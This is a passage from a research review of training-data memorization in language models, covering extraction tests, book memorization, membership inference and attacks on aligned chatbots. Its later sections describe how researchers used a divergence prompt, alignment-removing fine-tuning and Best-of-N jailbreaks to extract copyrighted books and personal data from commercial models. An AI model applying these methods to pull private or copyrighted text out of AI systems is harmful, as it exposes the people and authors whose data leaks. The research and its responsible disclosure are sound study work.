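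However, the usual test can overstate how much text leaks to a user who makes only a few attempts. The 2.8-billion-weight model had to be sampled about 17 times per passage before as many as 1.3% of the passages had an even chance of appearing. The choice of test can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same data, under the usual test, but GPT-Neo leaked more of the passages for any given number of samples and required probability.

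Both tests require an exact match, so a copy with one different comma doesn't count. A more useful quantity for prose would be the total probability of all continuations v that are close to the true text s:

p_near = Σ P(v | prompt), over all v with d(v, s) ≤ ε,

where d is the number of tokens that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn v into s. The difficulty is the number of possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a 50-token passage, there are more than a trillion ways to replace just one or two tokens. Random sampling is also slow, since it takes about 100,000 samples per passage to get a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.1%.

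Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found a way to estimate p_near with less computation. Their program builds continuations one token at a time. At each step it extends every partial continuation with each of the model's 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. At the final token it keeps all the results, up to 800, and adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the true text. The sum is a lower bound on p_near because the program may have dropped some close matches at earlier steps. The method takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

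This works because the model has few likely alternatives at most steps of a memorized text. For a 50-token continuation to have a total probability of at least 0.1%, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be at least about 87%, and at most nine tokens can differ from the model's first choice. Such a continuation will usually stay among the 20 best at every step.

The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data. The table shows the share of passages they could extract under each standard.

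| Standard for success | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| The single continuation built from the most likely tokens | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Total probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The usual test, shown in the top left, found less than a quarter of what the broadest test found. For *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, allowing near matches added 1,606 passages that the exact test had missed. The model had no chance of reproducing 1,289 of these exactly, often because of a difference as small as a space beside a dash. Allowing near matches makes less sense for phone numbers, since a single wrong digit renders one useless.

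### Books in open-weight models

An author can learn little about one book from averages over a training set. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models with downloadable weights. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that Meta and others are known to have used for training. The researchers picked 100 books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. They took a 100-token passage starting about every ten characters in each book and computed the probability that the model would produce the second half from the first. They counted the second half as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, and measured the share of the book's characters that fell inside at least one extracted half.

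The results varied greatly between books. Llama 3.1 70B memorized the most, but only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 were extractable from it, and for most of the 200 books the share was below 2%. Yet it memorized essentially all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. It gives the share of each book that lies in passages with at least the stated probability.

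| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1% or more | *Harry Potter*, 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 1% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on both books, so training on a book isn't enough to make a model memorize it. Popularity seems to matter, probably because people quote popular books all over the web. The seven largest models all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain famous lines that are widely copied online. Even Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce Bible passages and a line from a Barack Obama speech that one of the books quotes.

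The test supplies half of a passage to extract the other half, and a passage at the 0.1% threshold might take a thousand attempts, so a high share of extractable passages doesn't mean that anyone can get the whole book out. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to recover *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B starting from only its first few words. Their program searched for a highly probable continuation, added it to the prompt and repeated the step, dropping the oldest text as the prompt filled up. After a while the prompt consisted entirely of the model's own output. The only other input needed was a new chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have stopped at the end of a chapter.

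The program produced a nearly perfect copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is identical. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitalization and the marking of italics. The procedure involves no randomness, so repeating it with the same settings should produce the same text. Cooper and colleagues describe the result as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested, but *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also reports extracting four whole books almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model.

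How much a model memorizes varies from book to book, even among books by one author. This variation supports neither side's usual account in the copyright lawsuits. A model that can reproduce *Harry Potter* has evidently stored more than general statistics about language, but it is not a copy of everything it trained on. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are poorly suited to claims about memorization because the answer differs for each book.

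### Copying in ordinary conversations

Aerni and colleagues found that, without any attack, 7% to 15% of the text was copied, using prompts that they had written or collected. To check whether real use differed, they also examined 58,164 conversations from one public chat collection and 14,675 from another. Copying rates were similar, although the chats involved older models.

Explanatory texts, such as tutorials and encyclopedia entries, overlapped with the web three to ten times as much as creative writing did. Encyclopedia entries had an average overlap of over 27%, while half of the short stories written from Reddit prompts contained no copied string of 50 characters. In the most extreme cases, nearly the whole reply existed online, often in pieces from several pages. The longest copied passage was in a reply to a request for a tutorial on setting up a web server.

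These rates are not comparable to those from extraction studies, which usually require a match of 50 tokens, or 150 to 200 characters. The web data that Aerni and colleagues searched also ended in March 2022, so they did not count copies of newer pages.

### Personal data

There is much less evidence on personal data in base models. The GPT-2 study shows that a model can reveal a private person's contact details to someone who wasn't looking for them. It doesn't show how likely an attacker is to extract a chosen person's details, because Carlini and colleagues deliberately did not target anyone. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) reports that attacks aimed at a particular person or organization have had low success rates, which it attributes to weak associations in the models. A model may have stored a phone number without reliably connecting it to the owner's name. Hayes and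 colleagues tested phone numbers only to study repetition. They describe their coverage of personal data as cursory and recommend separate measurements for such data.

GPT-2 also revealed personal information in misleading ways. One sample attributed a real 2013 murder to one of the victims of a 2016 nightclub shooting. Each detail came from the training data, but the combination was false and defamatory. Other samples contained text that had since disappeared from its original web page, so deleting a page doesn't remove its contents from models already trained on it.

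Researchers often use books and news articles as a substitute for personal data because they are much easier to study. An extracted sentence from a novel can be published without exposing anyone, whereas Carlini and colleagues had to black out the details they found. It is also easier to show that a well-known book was in the training data than that a particular email was, and a model is unlikely to reproduce a long passage of distinctive prose by chance. The copyright lawsuits have also created practical demand for results on books.

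The substitution can overstate or understate the risk. A famous novel has many copies and quotations online, while a private record may occur once or twice, so the results for *Harry Potter* probably exaggerate the risk to the average person. But a phone number is only a few tokens long, so a test that requires 50 correct tokens will miss a leak in which the model gets the number right and the surrounding words wrong.

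## How can one tell that a text was in the training data?

A model may produce a sentence from its training data because it memorized the sentence or because the sentence is easy to predict. Anyone who offers extracted text as evidence has to rule out the second explanation. The problem is harder when the model never produces the text. An author who suspects that a developer trained on her book may have only the probabilities that the model assigns to her sentences. Membership inference tries to determine from those probabilities, or from other aspects of the model's behaviour, whether a text was in the training data.

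### Predictable text can look memorized

Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, which helps to rule out predictable text. Any competent model can finish a common phrase, but the probability that it reproduces someone else's exact wording by chance falls with each additional token. Some researchers, however, count matches as short as five words. A minimum length also doesn't prevent every error, because a model given one sentence repeated many times will continue the repetition for 50 tokens whether or not that text was in its training data.

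*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* proposes running the same extraction procedure on training texts and on similar texts that the model cannot have seen, then comparing the success rates. The rate on the unseen texts is the rate to expect without memorization.

In one extreme case, the researchers asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages that they pasted into the prompt. It copied 70.1% of 3,000 training passages exactly, but it also copied 70.6% of 3,000 unseen ones. Without the comparison to unseen passages, the first result would have looked like a great deal of extraction.

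Less obvious methods can fail in the same way. The adversarial compression test counts a text as memorized if a prompt shorter than the text can elicit it. Using slightly modified versions of the published code, the researchers found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B very likely to produce a famous 17-token saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. That prompt contained several words from the remark, which may be why the search succeeded. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's saying, but passing this test is not enough to show that it did.

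### A threshold with a known false-positive rate

The paper turns the matched comparison into a formal rule called a conformal test. The researcher gives each text a score, such as the probability that the model produces it from a fixed prompt, and scores N unseen control texts in the same way. The p-value of a candidate text s is

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1).

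The researcher claims that the model memorized s if p(s) is no larger than a false-positive rate chosen in advance. With 999 controls and a rate of 1%, s must score above the tenth-highest control. If nine controls score at least as high as s, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 1%, and s passes, but with ten the p-value is 1.1% and s fails.

This works because an unseen candidate, chosen in the same way as the controls, is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores. Its chance of landing in the top ten is therefore 1%, whatever the distribution of scores. With N controls, the p-value can never be smaller than 1/(N + 1), so 999 controls cannot support a claim at a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

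The 1% rate is an average over all the sets of controls the researcher might have drawn, so any one set may give a threshold that is somewhat too low or too high. The rate also applies to each candidate separately, so someone who tests 5,000 unseen texts should expect about 50 false claims.

### Ten tokens or fifty

The researchers applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B. Their candidates were 5,000 Wikipedia passages dated from 2021 to 2023, all in the training data, and their controls were 5,000 passages from 2024. They first ran the standard discoverable extraction test, with 50-token prompts.

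With continuations of ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive floor, which is the number of reproduced controls plus one, divided by 5,001, was 1.84%. That is about 24% of the training rate, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions are false positives. Because the model had trained on all of these passages, a false positive here is a passage it reproduced without having memorized it, and the comparison cannot identify which matches are false. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced only 0.74% of the training passages, but the floor was 0.04%. The model reproduced only one control at that length, and that control turned out to contain older text.

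Longer passages have an even greater advantage when the score is a probability. To keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%, a ten-token continuation must have a probability above 95% to count as memorized, because the model also gives very high probabilities to some continuations that were not in its training data. For a 50-token continuation, a probability of about one in 110,000 is enough. Although the model reproduces long passages less often, the researchers could identify 2.64% of the training passages as memorized at 50 tokens, compared with 1.06% at ten, after subtracting the false-positive rate.

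The results depend on the choice of controls. Twelve of the 5,000 controls contained text from before 2024, and removing them raised the measured rate of memorization from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting, so this kind of contamination makes the test too cautious. The opposite error is more worrying and could arise because articles from 2024 cover newer subjects, which a model trained on data up to the end of 2023 may predict less well. The threshold would then be too low, and the true false-positive rate would be higher than the stated one. The researchers accept that matching is a best effort and recommend that anyone making a claim state how they chose the controls.

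### Memorized but out of reach

For a single book there is no population to sample from, so the researchers used a simpler comparison. They took four books that were in Llama 3.1's training data and paired each with a later book by the same author. For instance, they paired *The Da Vinci Code* with Dan Brown's 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. They removed quotations of older text from the later book, found its most probable 50-token passage, and rounded that probability up to the next power of ten to set a threshold. They counted any passage in the older book with a probability above this threshold as memorized. For the version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹.

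Even probabilities this small can be evidence, because each is the product of 50 token probabilities. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ averages about 38% per token, and no passage that Brown himself wrote for *The Secret of Secrets* did better than that. A passage from *The Da Vinci Code* with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ averages about 63% per token, which is far more predictable than anything in the unseen book. Even so, someone would need about 30 billion attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. At a thousand attempts per second, the same chance of seeing a passage at 10⁻²¹ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

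By this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but someone could obtain only 12.3% of the book within 100,000 attempts. The paper therefore uses "extractable memorization" only for text that passes the matched comparison and that someone could also obtain in a realistic number of attempts. The larger figure may matter for a copyright claim about what the weights contain, while the smaller one is relevant to concerns about what strangers can get out of a chatbot.

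### Membership inference

Membership inference means determining whether a text was in the training data, even if the model can't recite it. The simplest test classifies a text as training data if the model's average loss per token on it falls below a threshold. This is a reasonable start because training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, but a nursery rhyme will have a low loss in almost any model and a page of chemical names will have a high one. Other tests try to correct for the difficulty of the text by subtracting another model's loss on it or dividing the loss by the text's compressed size, much as the GPT-2 attack did to rank samples.

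The likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, makes the correction separately for each text. The attacker trains many reference models in the same way as the target, each on a random half of a large pool of documents. About half of these models will have trained on any given text x. The attacker records the loss on x in each group, fits a bell curve to each set of losses, and computes

Λ(x) = (density of the target's loss among models trained with x) / (density of the target's loss among models trained without x).

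Suppose the losses average 2.70 in models trained with x and 2.90 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. If the target's loss is 2.65, the ratio is about 20, which is good evidence that x was in its training data. At 2.80, halfway between the averages, the ratio is 1 and the test is uninformative.

The conformal test is also a form of membership inference, but it compares different texts in one model, while LiRA compares one text across different models. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits the influence of any one training record, also limits how well any such test can work.

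### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers often summarize a membership test by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The AUC is the chance that the test gives a random training text a higher membership score than a random unseen text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

An average like this can hide how often a test is right when it flags a text, which is what an attacker or an accuser most needs to know. Suppose someone tests a million texts, of which 1,000 were in the training data. A test that recognizes 60% of training texts and wrongly flags 40% of unseen ones would flag 600 texts correctly and 399,600 wrongly. A test that recognizes only 10% of training texts but wrongly flags just one unseen text in 100,000 would flag 100 correctly and about ten wrongly. Only the second test is useful here, even though the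 first is more accurate on equal numbers of training and unseen texts (60% versus 55%).

For this reason, specialists prefer to report the share of training texts that a test finds at a low, fixed false-positive rate. *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, the research group SAFR AI's account of its own attacks, gives the example of a test with a poor AUC that still finds 20% of training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of unseen ones. Such a test poses a serious privacy risk to the people whose texts it finds.

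### Near-chance results on pretrained models

The usual tests work badly on pretrained language models by either measure. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five of them on the Pythia models, which were trained on a collection called the Pile. The Pile has a separate test portion, so the researchers could draw both the training texts and the unseen texts from the same sources. The table gives AUCs for the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion weights.

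| Source of the texts | Loss alone | Loss compared with another model |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 |
| General web pages | 0.516 | 0.582 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.506 | 0.559 |
| Computer code from GitHub | 0.678 | 0.559 |
| The whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.558 |

No test reached 0.6 on any model, except on GitHub code. Duan and colleagues attribute this partly to training on an enormous collection for only about one pass, which gives a model little opportunity to treat any one document differently. The tests did better on models trained for several passes over their data, so repeating some documents in training makes those documents easier to detect.

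Unseen text also overlaps with training text. In the unseen Wikipedia articles, 32.5% of seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data, and in biomedical papers 41.0% did. The tests worked better when the researchers chose unseen texts with less overlap. But overlap can't fully explain the results, because GitHub code had the most overlap of any source mentioned here, at 76.9%, and was also the easiest to classify.

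The tests also had the opposite problem. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in a training text, the tests often classified the edited version as unseen, sometimes more confidently than they did genuinely unseen texts. A lightly edited medical record reveals as much as the original, so a test this sensitive to wording can miss the leaks that matter most to privacy.

Newer methods have brought little improvement. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports that its attack reaches an AUC of 0.85 on GitHub code, compared with 0.81 for the loss alone, but only 0.50 to 0.53 on general web pages. A baseline labelled "Blind" reached 0.79 on the same code. If, as its name suggests, this baseline ignores the model, most of the apparent success on GitHub comes from differences between the files that were in the training data and those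 that were not.

### Comparing texts from different dates

Some earlier papers had reported AUCs of about 0.8. The researchers often didn't have the training data, so they treated texts from before the model's cutoff date as training texts and later ones as unseen. But texts from different years differ in subjects, names and vocabulary, so a test could score well by detecting that an article concerns a recent election, even if it couldn't detect whether the model had trained on the article.

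Duan and colleagues think this explains much of the earlier success. The problem is easy to miss because both sets may come from the same website and look alike to a casual reader. It also applies to the Wikipedia controls in the conformal test, although the 50-token continuations offer some protection, because a change of subject can easily shift an average loss slightly but is less likely to make an exact long passage highly probable.

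### What stronger attacks can do

A better test might succeed where tests that need little compute have done poorly. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA on a scale nobody had tried before in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to about 1 billion weights, each on up to 50 million web documents. Most of their attacks used 128 reference models, because doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

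LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its best AUC on models trained for one pass with the recommended amount of data for their size was 0.699, on a model with 85 million weights. On the largest model, its AUC was only 0.553. Repetition again made a large difference. On one small model, the AUC was 0.620 when trained for a single pass, and 0.744 when trained for two passes on half as much data. On a larger model, it reached 0.797 after ten passes.

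The verdicts on individual texts were also unstable. Many training texts had close to an even chance of being recognized, so changing the random order of the training data could reverse the result. Longer texts and texts used late in training were easier to detect.

The researchers then looked at the 1,000 texts about which the attack was most confident on one model. Of these, 713 were training texts, whereas guessing would have found about 500. None of the 713 could practically be extracted, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attacker can therefore detect that a model trained on a text without being able to extract it in practice, so a low extraction rate doesn't guarantee that membership is secret.

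Hayes and colleagues offer their results as an upper limit on what weaker attacks could achieve in the same setting. That setting differs greatly from that of a commercial model with hundreds of billions of weights, and an outsider seems unlikely ever to pay to train 128 copies of one. The limit also may not apply to attackers with different information. SAFR AI trained a classifier on the gradients that each text produces in a Pythia model, using 10,000 texts already known to be in or out of the training data. At low false-positive rates, the classifier found hundreds of times as many training texts as the usual tests. As few as 1,000 known texts were enough for good results, though the attacker normally also needs the model's weights.

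Fine-tuned models are much easier targets, because an attacker may have the base model for comparison. SAFR AI fine-tuned several models on 1,000 texts for one pass and divided each text's loss after fine-tuning by its loss before. This ratio identified about 95% of the fine-tuning texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model on patient records is therefore at greater risk from membership inference than the developer who pretrained the model.

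### Could a membership test convince a court?

A claimant who relies on a membership test has to state how often the test would give a positive result for a developer who had never used the text. There are two ways to estimate this rate, and both are hard for an outsider. One is to train comparable models without the text, which is enormously expensive and has to be done without knowing the developer's exact methods. The other is to test similar texts that the developer certainly didn't use. Without access to the training data, the only texts that clearly qualify are newer than the model, so the problem of dates arises again. On this argument, a high score alone cannot prove that a developer trained on a text, because nobody can say how likely that score would be if the developer hadn't.

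SAFR AI proposes that a court could get the missing information from the developer. An auditor would need only a small random sample of training and unseen texts, with their gradients, so the developer could keep most of its dataset secret. This would solve the problem of dates if the sample is random and resembles the disputed text. But the evidence comes from research models with up to 6.9 billion weights and a clean split between training and test data, and a commercial developer may not have such a split. A court with the power to demand the sample might instead order the developer to search its data for the text.

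Extraction gives better evidence when the model has memorized a long passage. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* found that 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* consisted of passages at least 100,000 times as probable as the threshold taken from Dan Brown's later novel. Over 50 tokens, that factor only raises the average probability per token from about 38% to 48%. But without memorization, it is hard to explain why more than half of *The Da Vinci Code* exceeds a level that no original passage in the later novel reached. The comparison has no formal false-positive rate, but a small mismatch between the two books is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

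In 2025 two teams, led by Ken Liu and John Morris, questioned even this kind of evidence, arguing that models can complete texts word for word without having explicitly trained on them. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* replies that neither team removed near-copies of training text from its supposedly unseen examples, so the models may have memorized those passages. The reply also limits what a claimant can prove, since a model could have learned a famous passage from quotations on other websites, and producing it doesn't establish that the developer used a particular copy of the book.

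A negative result also gives a developer little assurance that a text was not in the training data. Llama 3.1's training data included Joseph Finder's novel *Killer Instinct*, but only one of the book's overlapping 50-token windows scored above the threshold set by his later novel. Finder could not have used this test to show that Meta trained on his book.

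## What do aligned models reveal when they are attacked for their training data?

Researchers usually measure training-data extraction on base models. An aligned model answers a prompt instead of continuing it, and its developer may also have trained it to refuse requests for private or copyrighted text. If such a model reveals little training data, it may have memorized little, or its alignment training may keep memorized text out of its replies. Researchers can test which is true by trying to bypass that training, much as jailbreaks bypass a model's refusals.

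### Making ChatGPT stop acting like a chatbot

Nasr and colleagues started in 2023 with nine models whose training data is public, so that they could check every output. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and searched the training data for matching strings of at least 50 tokens. Depending on the model, memorized text made up 0.16% to 1.44% of the output and included 365,000 to 2.9 million different 50-token strings. A similar attack on GPT-2 had yielded only 604 confirmed texts, but most of the difference came from how the outputs were checked. The GPT-2 team had to search the web by hand, whereas a program can look up any string in a sorted index of the training data, so earlier attacks had probably extracted far more than anyone could verify.

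The researchers also based the 50-token minimum on a test. They measured the overlap between news articles written after their largest training dataset was complete. Apart from direct quotations, no match was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe.

The same attack extracted almost no training data from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so ChatGPT looked 50 times as private as any earlier model. The researchers suspected that its chat training was hiding memorized text, and they found a kind of prompt that makes the model "diverge", that is, abandon its conversational style and produce text like that of an ordinary web page. Under this attack, ChatGPT emitted training data 150 times as often as before and about three times as often as the base model.

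OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers merged several public web datasets into a nine-terabyte collection and checked the model's output against it. They recovered over ten thousand training examples for $200 in query fees. This count leaves out any training text that wasn't in their collection. The researchers estimated that more queries would extract over ten times as much.

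Estimates of this kind are difficult, as Nasr and colleagues explain with a problem from ecology. Suppose someone catches and marks N fish in a lake, later catches K fish, and finds marks on L of them. If all the fish are equally easy to catch, the lake holds about

N × K / L

fish. With N = 1,000, K = 500 and L = 100, that is 5,000. But a model produces some memorized strings far more readily than others, so the second catch contains too many familiar strings and the estimate comes out too low. The researchers preferred the Good–Turing method, which uses the share of strings seen only once so far to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. Even this can fall well short. From a billion tokens of output, it gave a lower bound of 3.6 million memorized strings for a version of GPT-Neo with 6 billion weights. With 500 times as much output, the researchers extracted over 30 million.

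They explain the ChatGPT result by saying that divergence undoes the effect of chat training and makes the model behave like a base model again. This fits the style of the output, but it doesn't by itself explain why ChatGPT leaked more than the base model did.

The output also included contact details, such as a real email address and phone number in one published example, although the prompt had not asked for any. An aligned model can therefore leak personal data, but this kind of attack does not let the attacker control whose data comes out.

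The team discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August, and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried. Several other people had noticed ChatGPT's strange output in early August but hadn't realized it was training data. A developer can block this attack fairly easily by filtering out such prompts or training the model to refuse them, but the memorized text would still be in the weights, and a different attack might extract it.

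In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, the same group (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) soon described two different attacks that undo a model's alignment. They used them to recover thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models. One of the attacks is fine-tuning. Cooper (2026), a co-author, explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the team fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service to weaken its alignment, and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles at least 50 tokens long. This attack exploits the same weakness that lets a few fine-tuning examples undo a model's refusals. Because the fine-tuned copy is no longer the model that the public uses, the result is better evidence of what the weights contain than of what ordinary users are likely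 to see.

### Whole books from commercial models

ChatGPT mostly leaked fragments from unpredictable sources. *Extracting books from production language models* describes a two-phase attempt in August and September 2025 to extract particular books from four commercial models.

In the first phase, the researchers took the opening sentence or two of a book and split it into a prefix, which they showed to the model, and a target, which they kept back. They asked the model to continue the prefix exactly as in the original. They then found the longest run of words that appeared in both the reply and the target, and computed

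s = (length of that run) / (length of the target).

The researchers went on to the second phase if s was at least 0.6. With a 20-word target, for example, the model had to reproduce at least 12 of the words in a row. They used this threshold only to decide whether to continue, and didn't count reaching it as extraction.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied when asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers used Best-of-N, which randomly alters a request until one version works. They altered only the instruction, not the book's text, and allowed up to 10,000 attempts. Best-of-N was the first jailbreak they tried, and it worked well enough that they didn't look for a better one.

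In the second phase, they kept asking the model to continue until it refused, output an end-of-book message, or reached a preset limit. They then measured how much of the book appeared in the output, counting only long passages that matched almost word for word. The table gives their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, each from a single run.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered |
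|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The result for Claude is the most direct evidence that jailbreaks and leakage are connected. A method designed to get harmful instructions out of chatbots also extracted nearly all of a copyrighted novel from Claude, and the attacker supplied only a few words from the novel's first page. The results for Gemini and Grok show that a jailbreak isn't always necessary, because a model that has memorized a book may recite it when asked.

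The table is a poor guide to which model memorized the most, because the researchers adjusted the procedure for each model to get as much text as they could. They warn against using the results to rank the models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% is a minimum, which could reflect stronger refusals, less memorization or both.

*Harry Potter* is also an extreme case. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of these experiments recovered 10% or less of the text. Claude reproduced four books almost in full, but only two were among these eleven; the other two were in the public domain. Most of the books were ones that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized heavily, so a random sample would probably have yielded even less.

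The researchers notified the four companies on 9 September 2025. By 29 November, Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application. When the 90-day waiting period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### Fine-tuning on one author, extracting another

A customer who fine-tunes a model may cause it to reproduce text from books that are not in the fine-tuning data. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a task that a company might well choose for a writing assistant. They cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarize each in about half its length, and trained the models to reconstruct the excerpts from the summaries. Then they gave the models summaries of excerpts from other books and generated 100 replies to each summary.

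They tested 81 books by 47 authors. For 30 of the books, they trained on other works by the same author. For the remaining 51, they trained only on the novels of Haruki Murakami, who had written none of them. Their main measure is coverage:

coverage = (words of the book that fall inside at least one match) / (words in the book).

A match is a run of at least five words that appears in both a reply and the book. The researchers removed any five-word run that was also in the prompt, because the summaries often contain exact phrases from the book.

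Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4%, and its longest match was 26 words. After fine-tuning, the three models' average coverage was 35.2% when trained on the same author and 48.5% when trained on Murakami. The second figure is probably higher because the 51 books include many bestsellers, and coverage rose with a book's popularity. GPT-4o had the highest coverage, at 91.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 85.9% of Stephenie Meyer's *Twilight*. The longest matches exceeded 460 words. According to the paper's abstract, the models reproduce "up to 85-90%" of held-out books.

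Training on other authors' novels gave almost the same results as training on Murakami's, across five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, also worked about as well, but stories written by a language model worked much less well. Liu and colleagues suggest that Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the models' pretraining data, and that training on familiar text restores access to other memorized text.

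Llama 3.1 405B allowed a more direct comparison, since Meta released both the base model and the aligned one. The base model's coverage reached 92.0%, with memorized stretches of up to 2,680 words. The aligned model's coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, but fine-tuning it on Murakami's novels raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The same pattern held for two French novels, although the fine-tuning used only English text. The model can't have learned other authors' sentences from Murakami's novels, so the aligned weights must have retained much of that text.

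### Cooper's objections

In September 2026 Cooper, who also worked on the book studies described above, published a detailed criticism. Cooper accepts the long matches as genuine extraction and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorized text in commercial models. Cooper objects mainly to coverage and to the conclusions about copyright that Liu and colleagues draw from it.

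One objection is that a five-word match is far too short, compared with the usual minimum of about 37 words. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" could come from any competent writer. The procedure also makes chance matches more likely, because a book of 300 excerpts leads to 30,000 replies, about 100 times as much text as the book itself. If a matching phrase occurs six times in the book, all six places count as covered even if the model produced the phrase only once. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% although no reply contained a run of more than 20 words from the excerpt it was meant to reproduce. Fine-tuned GPT-4o, for instance, covered 43.0% of Ali Hazelwood's *The Love Hypothesis*, with no match longer than 17 words.

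The summaries create another problem because they give the model the characters, the events and their order. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions that Frodo and his companion Sam decided late one night to go down to the marsh. The model then writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which happens to match the book. The program counts all eight words because no five of them appear in a row in the summary. A good writer who had never seen the book could have produced the same sentence from the summary. The risk was greater for GPT-4o, because the published code instructed it to use every sentence of the summary in order.

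A matched comparison with books published after the models' training could measure both effects, but the researchers did not run one. Cooper argues that the experiment with machine-written stories is no substitute, because it changes the fine-tuning data and still tests a book the models had probably seen. The table shows the results for Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, including the longest match in a single reply.

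| Model | Trained on machine-written stories | Trained on Murakami |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4%, longest match 18 words | 72.3%, longest match 425 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2%, longest match 64 words | 70.8%, longest match 326 words |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.3%, longest match 90 words | 50.6%, longest match 244 words |

Cooper points out that a coverage of 19.4% can't mean both almost no extraction in a control experiment and extraction of a fifth of a book in the main one. Training GPT-4o on the stories tripled its coverage from 6.3% but did not lengthen its longest match. The other two models produced some long matches after the same training, so their coverage probably includes some real memorization as well as false positives.

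Cooper also criticizes the paper for not reporting what the experiments cost, and estimates that GPT-4o's replies alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 per book. Someone who paid this would get fragments mixed with invented text, possibly in the wrong order, and would need the real book to write the summaries and to recognize which fragments were genuine. Cooper therefore rejects the suggestion that the output could replace a purchased copy.

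### Which claims survive?

Cooper was responding to an earlier version of the paper. The current version reports how long the matches are, which makes the coverage figures much easier to interpret. The next table sorts the covered words by the length of the longest match that contains them.

| Length of match | Trained on Murakami | Trained on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
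| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

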